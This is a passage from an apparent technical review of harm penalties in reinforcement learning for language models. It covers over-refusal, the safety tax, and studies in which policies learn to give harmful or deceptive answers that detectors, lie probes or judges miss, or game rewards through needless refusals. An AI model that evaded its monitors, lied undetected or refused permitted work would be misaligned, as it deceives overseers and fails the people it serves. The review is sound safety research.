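Harmful answers therefore score at most −10 and refusals at most −5, however highly the helpfulness model rates them. The refusal penalty applies even when the request is plainly criminal, so the model scores highest by offering a safe alternative.

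The hybrid reward encourages refusal while harmful answers are common and discourages it once helpful answers have replaced most of them, because the training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, compares answers within a group. If a safe, helpful answer has H = 2, a group with four unsafe answers, three refusals and one helpful answer has an average reward of −6.6, and each refusal gets an advantage of +0.41. In a group with one unsafe answer, three refusals and four helpful answers, the average is −2.1 and each refusal gets an advantage of −0.65.

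The training prompts were harmful requests, some of them disguised, from the WildJailbreak dataset. The team sampled eight answers to each and dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left about 13,700 examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. None of the prompts was harmless, so the guard-only reward never favoured answering over refusing.

The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. WildGuard graded safety and counted refusals, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, graded safety separately. Qwen3Guard was not used for grading. The last three columns show accuracy in competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

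| Mode and reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refused | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, original | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, original | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
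| Thinking, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model is perfectly safe by WildGuard's standard but nearly useless on these prompts. The refusal rate does not separate harmful from harmless prompts, but if it covers all 2,210, the non-thinking model refused about 2,135. At most 2,000 of those were harmful, so it refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%. The hybrid model's refusals don't allow a similar estimate, because anywhere from none to all of the roughly 117 could have been on harmless prompts.

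The hybrid model's safety is also less certain than WildGuard's 98.1% suggests, because Qwen3-235B rated only 86.5% of the same answers safe. Qwen3-235B found about seven times as many unsafe answers as WildGuard did (13.5% against 1.9%), compared with only one and a half times as many for the original model. Penalising refusals of harmful requests may have produced more borderline answers, on which the judges' rules differ. The model may also have learned to write harmful text that guard models fail to detect. People would have to label the disputed answers to settle the question.

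In thinking mode, the guard-only model refused 95.2% of the safety prompts yet scored slightly higher than the original model on AIME25. Mathematics problems don't look dangerous, so a correctness test can miss blanket refusal entirely, as a safety test does. A little of the damage was visible on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, where the guard-only model's win rate fell from 13.7% to 11.7%, while the hybrid model's rose to 16.6%.

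The largest loss of correctness was the hybrid model's drop on GPQA in thinking mode, from 55.9 to 51.2. The drop would be about nine questions on the widely used 198-question version of the test, so part of it may be chance. But the hybrid model also scored below the original model on the other two tests in thinking mode. Refusals of science questions are an unlikely cause, because the guard-only model refused far more and lost less correctness.

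### Making refusal less attractive

A refusal penalty is the most direct remedy, but applying it regardless of the prompt also discourages justified refusals. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) makes the reward depend on the prompt. A safe response receives 1.5 on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a merely sensitive one. On sensitive prompts, an answer that complies receives another 1.0, but a refusal does not. Such scores need checking for unintended rankings. If the safety and compliance rewards are added together, an unsafe answer that complies with a sensitive request receives 1.0, while a refusal receives 0.5.

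Developers can also add a helpfulness term that applies only to harmless prompts. After their early failure, Kim and colleagues used a safety score as the reward on harmful prompts and a helpfulness score on harmless ones, and this worked better than a single preference score for everything. A weakness is that no detector checks the answers to prompts labelled harmless. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using, on harmless prompts,

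r = min(s, (s + u + o)/3)

where s, u and o are scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. A refusal with s = 1, u = 0.1 and o = 0.7 earns 0.6 instead of 1, and an unsafe answer can never earn more than its safety score. Chen and colleagues also apply a KL penalty on harmless prompts only, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour there and leaves it free to change on harmful ones. On Qwen3-8B, the two measures together cut refusals of harmless prompts from 14.4% to 1.2%. With only the new reward the rate was 6.6%, and with only the KL penalty 7.8%.

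A helpfulness term helps most when the training data include harmless prompts that the model is tempted to refuse. Kim and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary instructions with prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound toxic. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding such prompts to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Refusals on three sets of harmless prompts fell from an average of 47.7% to 22.3%, while average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The original model had refused only 4.7%, so the added prompts removed less than two thirds of the increase in refusals. The drop on XSTest, from 42% to 10%, is better evidence than the average, because one of the other two test sets comes from the same source as the added prompts.

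*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the phrases in harmful training prompts that come to trigger refusals, and shows that models are more likely to refuse harmless questions that are closer in meaning to those phrases. Training on harmless prompts built around the same phrases reduced over-refusal more than training on generic harmless data. A developer can apply this by collecting the harmless prompts that the current model refuses and looking for what they have in common.

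Rewarding safe partial help, as OpenAI's safe-completions does, gives the model an alternative to refusing. Sun and colleagues include this as one of four rewards on harmful prompts. A language model first lists safe, relevant advice for each prompt, and the grader then checks the answer against that list. A stock refusal with a vague suggestion is therefore less likely to earn full credit.

Letting the model reason before it answers gives only limited help. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tested four reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning rarely explored a harmful reading of the request, and when it did, the answer tended to become harmful too. They took this as a sign that the reasoning often just confirms a decision already made. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward for harmful content in its reasoning,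 up to a cap, and another for a safe final answer. It balanced safety and refusal better than the other open models of its size that they compared. The method is a poor fit for products that show users the reasoning, and it conflicts directly with rewards like Qwen3Guard's, which penalise unsafe reasoning.

The same training recipe can reduce refusals of harmless tasks in one model and increase them in another. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments with agents, training made the overcautious Phi-4 refuse fewer harmless tasks, but the same training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's refusal rate on them from 13% to 23%. Developers therefore have to measure over-refusal for each model they train, even when they reuse a published reward.

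### Over-refusal as a way of gaming the reward

In July 2026, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied over-refusal with deliberately lopsided rewards. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depends mainly on whether the model refused:

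| Prompt | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |

If a prompt has probability p of being risky and is otherwise harmless, refusing earns an average reward of 3p − 1.5(1 − p) and answering earns −3p + 1.5(1 − p), so refusing earns more when p is above one third. In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 234 of 649 prompts were risky, or 36%. A model that couldn't tell risky prompts from harmless ones would therefore average +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. In the set with ambiguous prompts, it would average +0.72 by refusing everything and about zero by answering everything. The reward also subtracts 0.01 per word, which further favours short refusals.

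A much larger model then judged which outputs had gamed the reward, for example through needless refusals, stock phrases or irrelevant answers. It judged that 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs (2 billion parameters) had done so without ambiguous prompts, and 48.1% with them. For the largest model (32 billion), the share was still 18.3% without them. These figures include failures other than needless refusals, but refusals also became more common when Yao and colleagues added ambiguous prompts.

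In several of the runs, outputs that received a higher reward than the starting model's were more likely than outputs overall to be gaming the reward. The failures were therefore not just left over from the starting model.

A second reward gave credit for words shared with a reference answer and scored refusing an ambiguous prompt lower than answering it. Gaming fell to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest, although the experiment does not show which change was responsible. When Yao and colleagues added credit for naming objects in the picture, gaming rose again at every model size, because a model can list objects without answering the question. In a separate test on charts, using a vision model to judge whether the answer fitted the image reduced gaming from 10.0% to 8.5%. A helpfulness term meant to prevent refusal therefore needs a reliable judge, because otherwise the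 model can earn that credit without being helpful.

### How large is the safety tax?

Researchers had written about an "alignment tax" on capability since 2021. In *Safety Tax* (March 2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models. They took s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-Instruct that other researchers had trained on examples of long reasoning, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples. One version used direct refusals with a short, fixed passage of reasoning, and another used examples with long reasoning from the SafeChain dataset.

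| Model | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B, direct refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Safety training on direct refusals lowered the model's score by 31 points and left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as something that "inevitably" happens.

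Their own results suggest that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the examples. Five passes over the same short reasoning probably taught the model to stop reasoning early, which would hurt it on hard problems even if the examples had nothing to do with safety. Training on SafeChain's longer reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 points. A DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain lost just one point on GPQA, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. However, its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

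In November 2025, Cho, Song and colleagues reported in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code with checkable answers left safety intact. The share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average, whereas it rose by 25 points in models fine-tuned on worked examples. The study tested how reasoning training affects safety, so it doesn't show that a harm penalty leaves reasoning intact.

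The comparison is also uneven because the 32-billion-parameter model that Cho and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning improved only from 13.3% to 16.7% on the AIME24 mathematics test, while the two models fine-tuned on examples reached 53.3% and 60.0%. The average also obscures a rise in the reinforcement learning model's harmful answers, from 9.9% to 15.7%, on the largest set of harmful prompts.

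Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays the same if, among the model's ways of answering a prompt, being correct is statistically independent of being safe. The same mathematics applies with the roles reversed. If a model maximises a safety reward with a KL penalty, its expected correctness on a prompt changes by

Cov(c, w) / E[w], with w = exp(safety reward/β)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the covariance and average are over the original model's answers. Refusals make the covariance negative on harmless prompts, because they are safe but never correct. Suppose the original model answers a harmless chemistry question correctly 80% of the time and refuses otherwise. If the detector wrongly flags a tenth of the correct answers and a strong penalty eliminates those, the correct share falls to 0.72/0.92, or 78%. If the detector flags half of them, it falls to 67%.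 On this account the tax is largely a matter of false alarms, and a mathematics test that triggers none will not show it.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported results for the same methods on four reasoning models. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on mathematics and science, followed by refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning on direct refusals | Plain GRPO | Their full method |
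|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 / 0.8% | 74.3 / 32.0% | 75.7 / 0.8% | 78.0 / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 / 0.4% | 78.0 / 37.6% | 78.1 / 2.0% | 80.6 / 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill-7B | 69.2 / 1.2% | 67.6 / 43.6% | 67.5 / 6.4% | 70.5 / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill-8B | 67.7 / 0.4% | 62.9 / 50.0% | 63.3 / 25.6% | 67.9 / 0.4% |

Training on direct refusals, which had lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning score by 31 points, lowered these models' scores by at most five, and Qwen3-8B's score rose. But it made all four models refuse between a third and a half of the harmless prompts. Anyone who measured only reasoning would have concluded that the training had not harmed the Qwen models. Flat refusals can hardly teach science, so the rise in Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 50.7 to 59.4 probably reflects how the model formats or finishes its answers.

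Sun and colleagues found a similar range. Reinforcement learning with a single safety signal, by either PPO or GRPO, lowered average accuracy on mathematics, code and general knowledge by between 0.9 and 3.8 points in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their own method trains on safety and reasoning problems together and compares the two updates before applying them. If the safety update gₛ points partly against the reasoning update gᵣ, it removes the conflicting part:

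g̃ₛ = gₛ − min(0, gₛ·gᵣ)/|gᵣ|² · gᵣ

With gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−1, 2), for instance, the corrected safety update is (0, 2), which no longer conflicts with the reasoning update. With the correction, the average change in accuracy was between −0.7 and +1.5 points. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on a programming test. The correction protects only the reasoning problems in the training mix, and only for small steps.

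These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they differ in training method and starting model. Fine-tuning on short refusals from another source can change how a model reasons about everything, while reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already produces. The same GRPO training reduced accuracy in the DeepSeek models but not in the Qwen3 models. In measurements so far, reinforcement learning with a harm reward has lowered scores on standard tests by roughly zero to five points, and over-refusal is often the larger loss.

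### Measurements to report together

XSTest and OR-Bench are the usual tests of over-refusal. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. OR-Bench is much larger, and its prompts come from language models that wrote harmful prompts, rewrote them into harmless ones that still sound toxic, and kept those that a model would be likely to refuse. Prompts used in training can't also serve as a test, so Kim and colleagues trained on OR-Bench and tested on XSTest. With only 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a refusal rate of 1.2% means three refusals, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.5%.

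| Measurement | Test prompts | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, including severity | Harmful requests, plain and disguised | Blanket refusal |
| Over-refusal | XSTest, OR-Bench and look-alikes from the application's own field | Harmful answers; blank or off-topic replies |
| Correctness | Mathematics, code and science with known answers | Refusal of prompts that look dangerous |
| Helpfulness | Ordinary requests, and safe answers to ambiguous ones | Convincing errors |

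Refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts belong in separate columns, next to the original model's rates. All the measurements should come from the same saved version of the model. The safety scores that Sun and colleagues publish for their main 7-billion-parameter model match those of the version trained without look-alikes, which refused 47.7% of harmless prompts. Combining those scores with the other version's 22.3% refusal rate would mix results from two different versions.

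A single combined score can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues rank models by the harmonic mean of safety and the share of harmless prompts answered. A model trained on SafeChain scored 73.9 because it answered 98% of harmless prompts, although it was safe on only 59% of harmful ones. Their own model without look-alikes was safe on 99% of harmful prompts but scored lower, at 68.4, because it answered only 52% of harmless ones. Which model is better depends on the application, so a developer needs to see both rates.

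## When a penalty teaches the model to evade the detector

A policy can avoid a harm penalty by refusing, but also by evasion, which means giving harmful answers that the detector misses.

Under the basic objective, a flagged answer receives R − λ and an unflagged one receives R. A harmful answer that the detector misses therefore receives R however large λ is, so raising the penalty doesn't discourage it. Whether it receives more reward than a harmless, unflagged answer depends only on their task rewards.

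### What the penalty weight can change

Suppose that, for one type of prompt, the original model gives a harmless answer 90% of the time, a harmful answer that the detector flags 9.5% of the time, and a harmful answer that the detector misses 0.5% of the time. Harmful answers earn a task reward of 1 and harmless answers earn 0.5. The detector never flags a harmless answer. With a KL weight of β = 0.25, the closed-form solution of the basic objective gives the best policy for each λ.

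| λ | Harmless | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, undetected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.9% | 42.8% | 2.3% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87.2% | 9.2% | 3.6% | 72% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 0.03% | 3.9% | 0.6% |

The penalty cuts harmful answers from 45% of all answers to 4%. But undetected harmful answers become more common as λ rises, going from 2.3% of all answers without a penalty to 3.9%. The catch rate falls sharply even though the detector has not changed, because it misses almost all the harmful answers that remain. A developer who counted only flagged answers would conclude that 0.03% of answers were harmful.

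The 3.9% does depend on two other quantities, the task reward for harmless answers and β. If harmless answers also earned a task reward of 1, undetected harm would end at about 0.6%. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.25, it would end at 45%. Giving more credit to good harmless answers, as OpenAI's safe-completions approach does, therefore reduces the incentive for evasion, which a heavier penalty cannot do.

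The closed form describes the end of an ideal training run. During training, GRPO can directly reinforce only the answers that the policy samples. Suppose a group of eight contains five flagged harmful answers, one undetected harmful answer and two harmless ones, with the same task rewards as before. Without a penalty, the undetected answer has an advantage of +0.58, like the other harmful ones. With λ = 1, its advantage rises to +2.12 because the flagged answers lower the group's average, while the harmless answers get +0.71. With λ = 10, the undetected answer gets +1.36 and the harmless ones get +1.25. The undetected answer has a higher advantage than the harmless ones at any weight, but if the group had contained no undetected harmful answer, only the harmless answers would have had a positive advantage under either penalty.

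The original model already produced a few harmful answers that the detector missed, and training removed the ones the detector caught. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone or containing any representation of the detector, so "evasion" here refers only to the result.

A weak penalty gives a model little incentive to change its behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) penalised reward hacking rather than harmful output, and varied the penalty's weight from half to twice the reward for correctness. When the weight was low or the monitor caught only a small share of hacks, the models learned the hack despite the occasional penalty, without first learning to evade the monitor. Higher weights and catch rates suppressed hacking more effectively, but too much pressure can encourage evasion, according to the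 paper.

A heavier penalty suppressed the behaviour, which is consistent with the table because the formula ignores the spillover between similar answers that also causes over-refusal. Through this spillover, a strong penalty early in training may remove some undetected harmful answers along with the flagged ones, but a developer can't count on it to affect every form of harmful answer.

### Random and systematic misses

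A policy can learn to exploit a detector's misses only if they depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward checkers, calls such errors systematic and all others random.

For example, two detectors might both catch 90% of the original model's harmful answers. The first misses a random tenth of them, so a harmful answer loses 0.9λ on average, however the policy words it. The second always catches nine of ten equally common forms of harmful answer and never catches the tenth, so the policy can avoid the penalty by switching to that form. Most detectors in use resemble the second, because a fixed classifier always classifies the same text the same way.

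A larger λ can make up for random errors, which only weaken the signal, but not for systematic misses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Dorner, Staab and Vechev, 2026) tested systematic errors in controlled experiments on arithmetic. Wrongly rejecting correct answers had much the same effect as random noise. Wrongly accepting incorrect answers, which corresponds to missing harmful ones, caused anything from an early plateau to a collapse in performance, depending on the pattern of errors rather than the overall error rate.

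Which weakness will a policy find? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with language-model judges that checked mathematics answers. The unwanted behaviour was earning credit without solving the problem, not harm. For each of 14 known weaknesses, they multiplied three numbers:

exposure = N · p · q

Here N is the number of answers per training step (256), p is the share of the policy's answers that exploit the weakness, and q is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts such answers. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

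Lyu and colleagues at first found only 19 such answers in about 175,000 samples from their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. They then fine-tuned the model to produce such answers at set rates before reinforcement learning began. Exploitation followed in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure. Ranking the weaknesses by the judge's error rate q alone identified the first one exploited in six runs, and ranking them by the model's own tendency p alone did so in two. In the main runs, no weakness with a starting exposure below about 1.9 took hold.

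Auditing the detector alone is therefore not enough, because a serious gap may stay harmless while the policy rarely samples answers that fall into it. A smaller gap is more urgent if the policy often produces such answers. For harm, the equivalent of q is the detector's miss rate for one particular form of harmful answer. The figure of 1.9 should not be carried over, since it comes from one small model and one set of training settings. Closing the gap that a policy has found also helps only briefly if others remain. In two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading weakness by rule, exploitation of another began only 10 and 20 steps later than the original exploitation had.

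Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to these problems, compared with almost two thirds on easy ones. An undeserved reward on a hard problem therefore stood out more from the others in its group and produced about 2.6 times the advantage. For a harm penalty, the comparable prompts are those where harmless answers seldom earn a high reward. On such prompts, an undetected harmful answer may be the only one in its group that does.

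### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) give the fullest evidence on when evasion happens, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They penalised deception, which they define narrowly as an answer that contradicts facts given earlier in the conversation. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background facts include that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

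The experiment imitates a developer with two groups of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth as long as they don't recognise it, while expensive labellers prefer the truth. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive labellers review. It is a probe on the middle layer of the original model, trained on 5% of the data. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards:

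- undetected lie: +2
- truthful answer: +1
- detected lie: −1

They turned these rewards into preferences between the two answers in each pair. An undetected lie was preferred to the truthful answer about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or GRPO. DPO uses fixed pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and the model generates no answers during training. For GRPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to score groups of eight answers sampled from the policy. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels in 91% of cases.

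| Method | Detector's catch rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The transition between the two GRPO results is sharp. Below a catch rate of about 70%, the policies lied on the vast majority of questions, and the detector used in their training rarely flagged the lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the catch rate fell, and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

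A simple calculation from the published rewards, which is not one of the experiment's results, shows how much the policies must have adapted. If a policy lies in the same way as the dataset, and the detector catches a share c of those lies, the average reward for lying is

−1·c + 2·(1 − c) = 2 − 3c

A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so lying earns more on average only if the catch rate, c, is below one third. A lie like those in the dataset would earn an average of 0.29 at a catch rate of 57% and −0.1 at 70%. The GRPO policies still became deceptive at both rates, because the catch rate measured on the dataset's lies no longer applied to the lies they were telling.

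An undetected lie earned more than the truth at every catch rate, so the best possible policy was always to lie undetected. The policies trained with good detectors stayed honest because training did not find that policy. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn from. Of 60,000 lies, a detector with a 95% catch rate misses 3,000, while one with a 57% catch rate misses almost 26,000.

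A test with a stronger reward model supports this. The model learned directly from the reward assigned to each answer instead of from noisy preferences, and policies trained with it needed a catch rate about 15 percentage points higher to become honest. It was better at predicting rewards, and therefore at predicting what the detector would miss. Scarcity is probably not the whole explanation, however. When the catch rate dropped from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose from 35% to 55%, while the policy's rate of lying rose from about 25% to about 90%.

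### Exploration and the KL penalty

GRPO and DPO used the same labelled pairs, and Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between them to exploration. GRPO compares several of the policy's own answers to the same question, so it can learn what separates a rewarded lie from a penalised one. DPO has only one fixed pair per question, so it can learn little more than that the labels increasingly favour lies.

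DPO is not a simple replacement, though. Cundy and Gleave note that learning from a model's own samples generally performs better, and a developer who wants to reward newly written answers needs such samples. But more exploration still gives a policy more chances to find what a detector misses.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a catch rate of about 70%, around 90% of the GRPO policy's answers were undetected lies when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05. The share of lies fell towards zero as β increased. At a catch rate of about 90%, β made much less difference. With DPO, β made hardly any difference, and fewer than 10% of answers were lies even when it was very small.

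Cundy and Gleave's default β was 0.1, more than twice the value in *DeepSeekMath* and 100 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. The comparison is rough because β's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, but it suggests that a developer who copies training settings from mathematics may remove a protection against evasion of a learned detector. The protection works only if the reference model is honest, and it also slows the learning of useful behaviour.

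Based on these results, Cundy and Gleave recommended a catch rate above 90%, a strong KL penalty towards a trusted model, and methods that explore less. Lowering the detector's threshold raises the catch rate but also causes more false alarms. Their detector could catch more than 99% of lies only with a false-alarm rate above 10%.

In the main experiment, such false alarms did not corrupt the labels, because an expensive labeller confirmed that the answer was truthful. A harm penalty usually has no such second review, so a variant in which every flagged answer got −1, true or not, is a closer match. This variant gave similar results at catch rates between 50% and 90%. In preliminary runs, lying became more common again above 90%, where false alarms were frequent. This may be because truthful answers with a negative reward gave the reward model more information about what the detector flags.

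### Larger models

Larger models could make evasion either less or more likely. Their activations separate lies from truth more clearly, which helps a probe, but they also learn more from few examples, which helps a reward model pick up the detector's gaps. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (mid-2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues from the same research group tested this on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion, again penalising deception on DolusChat.

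The experiments used a variant of GRPO. A fixed KL coefficient β lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, so β was adjusted during training to hold the KL divergence at about 0.15. An answer counted as undetected deception if it was a lie that the detector did not flag at one fixed threshold, regardless of the threshold used in training.

At a catch rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline with model size was clear in the Llama models at catch rates of 80% or more. At lower rates the decline was weaker and depended on a single run of the largest model. In the Qwen models the decline was clear at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below.

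The trend is encouraging, but one in seven of the largest model's answers was still an undetected lie, even though the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data. A high catch rate on existing text does not guarantee a similarly low rate of harm after training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that detectors with lower catch rates led to reward models that more often scored undetected lies above honest answers, and that those reward models led to more deceptive policies. At catch rates of 80% or less, this preference for undetected lies grew stronger with model size. The larger policies were still more honest, apparently because they started from more honest reference models. In most comparisons, the reference model's own deception predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preference did. This is a statistical analysis of finished runs, so it can't prove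 why the larger policies were more honest. But it fits the role of the KL penalty in the earlier study, and implies that a developer should measure undetected harm in the reference model before training starts.

The main weakness was a mismatch between the detector's training data and the answers it had to judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, when set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful answers with a Llama model and 1.9% with a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other collections of lies and truths flagged 3.7% to 14% with Llama and 43% to 67% with Qwen. If a harm detector wrongly flagged 43% of a policy's harmless answers, no penalty weight would be usable in the earlier example with task rewards of 0.3 and 0.8.

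Giving every flagged answer a reward of −1, which is the closer match to a harm penalty, worked about as well as the version with expensive labellers. Both left roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception at catch rates of 90% or more. Cundy and Gleave had seen lying rise when false alarms were frequent, but that rise did not reappear, even when the detector flagged up to half of the truthful answers. The earlier result may therefore have been due to chance in a small number of runs.

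### More accurate judges

Both lie-detector studies varied the catch rate mainly by moving the threshold of a single kind of detector. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared different judges instead. The unwanted behaviour was giving wrong answers to school mathematics problems that a judge accepts as correct. The judges had no access to the reference solution. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained by GRPO without a KL penalty.

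Wang measured each judge's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The table gives results for the smaller policy. At the start, each judge's threshold was set to accept 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | AUC at start | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
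| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge became much less reliable on the answers that training produced. The best judge limited the damage but still accepted about three times as large a share of wrong answers as before training. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit.

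The evidence is mixed on whether the gap in ability between judge and policy matters more than the judge's own accuracy. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was exploited 3.5 times sooner than the judge with the smaller lead. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, so the results provide little evidence about small guard models that supervise much larger policies, a common arrangement for harm penalties.

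Accuracy before training is also an imperfect guide. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge started out almost equal but ended 13 points apart. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems. The policy exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept the policy's particular non-answers. Higher accuracy helps on the whole, but a judge with high average accuracy can still make systematic errors.

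### From lies to toxic and dangerous answers

A reader can usually recognise toxicity from the text alone, but may need to know the facts to recognise a lie. This difference is smaller in DolusChat, because the conversation always contains the facts that expose the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a monitor reading the text would do better on this dataset than their probes did.

Visible answers mainly make evasion easier to discover afterwards, since people or a second detector can read a sample of the unflagged ones. The model still has an incentive to evade, because the reward depends on what the training detector flags rather than what a careful reader would notice, and toxicity scorers are known to miss polite abuse.

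The task reward is a more important difference. DolusChat gives an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth, whereas toxic language seldom makes an answer more correct or more helpful. In the endless-loop example, the civil and contemptuous answers both named the bug and earned a reward of 1, so the task reward does not favour contempt that the detector misses. The exceptions are requests where the insult is the task, such as a demand for a cruel joke about a named person.

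Penalising dangerous instructions is much closer to the lie-detector experiments than penalising toxicity is. A reward model for helpfulness will often score complete instructions above a safe partial answer, which recreates the gap between +2 and +1 in those experiments. Instructions for a weapon are also just as dangerous in neutral language, whereas a toxic answer reworded to avoid being flagged may have become milder, which is at least part of what the developer wanted. Findings about evasion in deception therefore apply better to hazardous information than to rudeness, even though both fall under the same harm penalty.

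The detector also enters training differently. In both lie-detector studies it influenced only the preference labels, so the policy learned about its gaps through a reward model. With a harm penalty, the detector usually scores every sampled answer directly. The shortage of examples that seems to have kept some policies honest then offers less protection, because each undetected harmful answer gets its full reward at once. Catch rates of 70% or 90% are therefore poor design targets for a harm penalty, and the safe level could be higher.

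Training with a detector in the reward does not always teach the model to evade it. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a related study that put deception probes in the reward and found that a strong enough KL penalty or a large enough penalty weight could prevent evasion. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, the most direct test on harmful content, undetected harm fell in every run that used the Jev judge's probability as the reward.

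## Choosing which text is judged and what happens to flagged answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer has to decide whether the detector reads that reasoning or only the final answer. The developer also has to decide what happens to flagged answers. The usual response is to subtract reward, but the developer can also leave flagged answers out of the update or change the training prompt to permit the unwanted behaviour.

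### Final answer only, or the reasoning too

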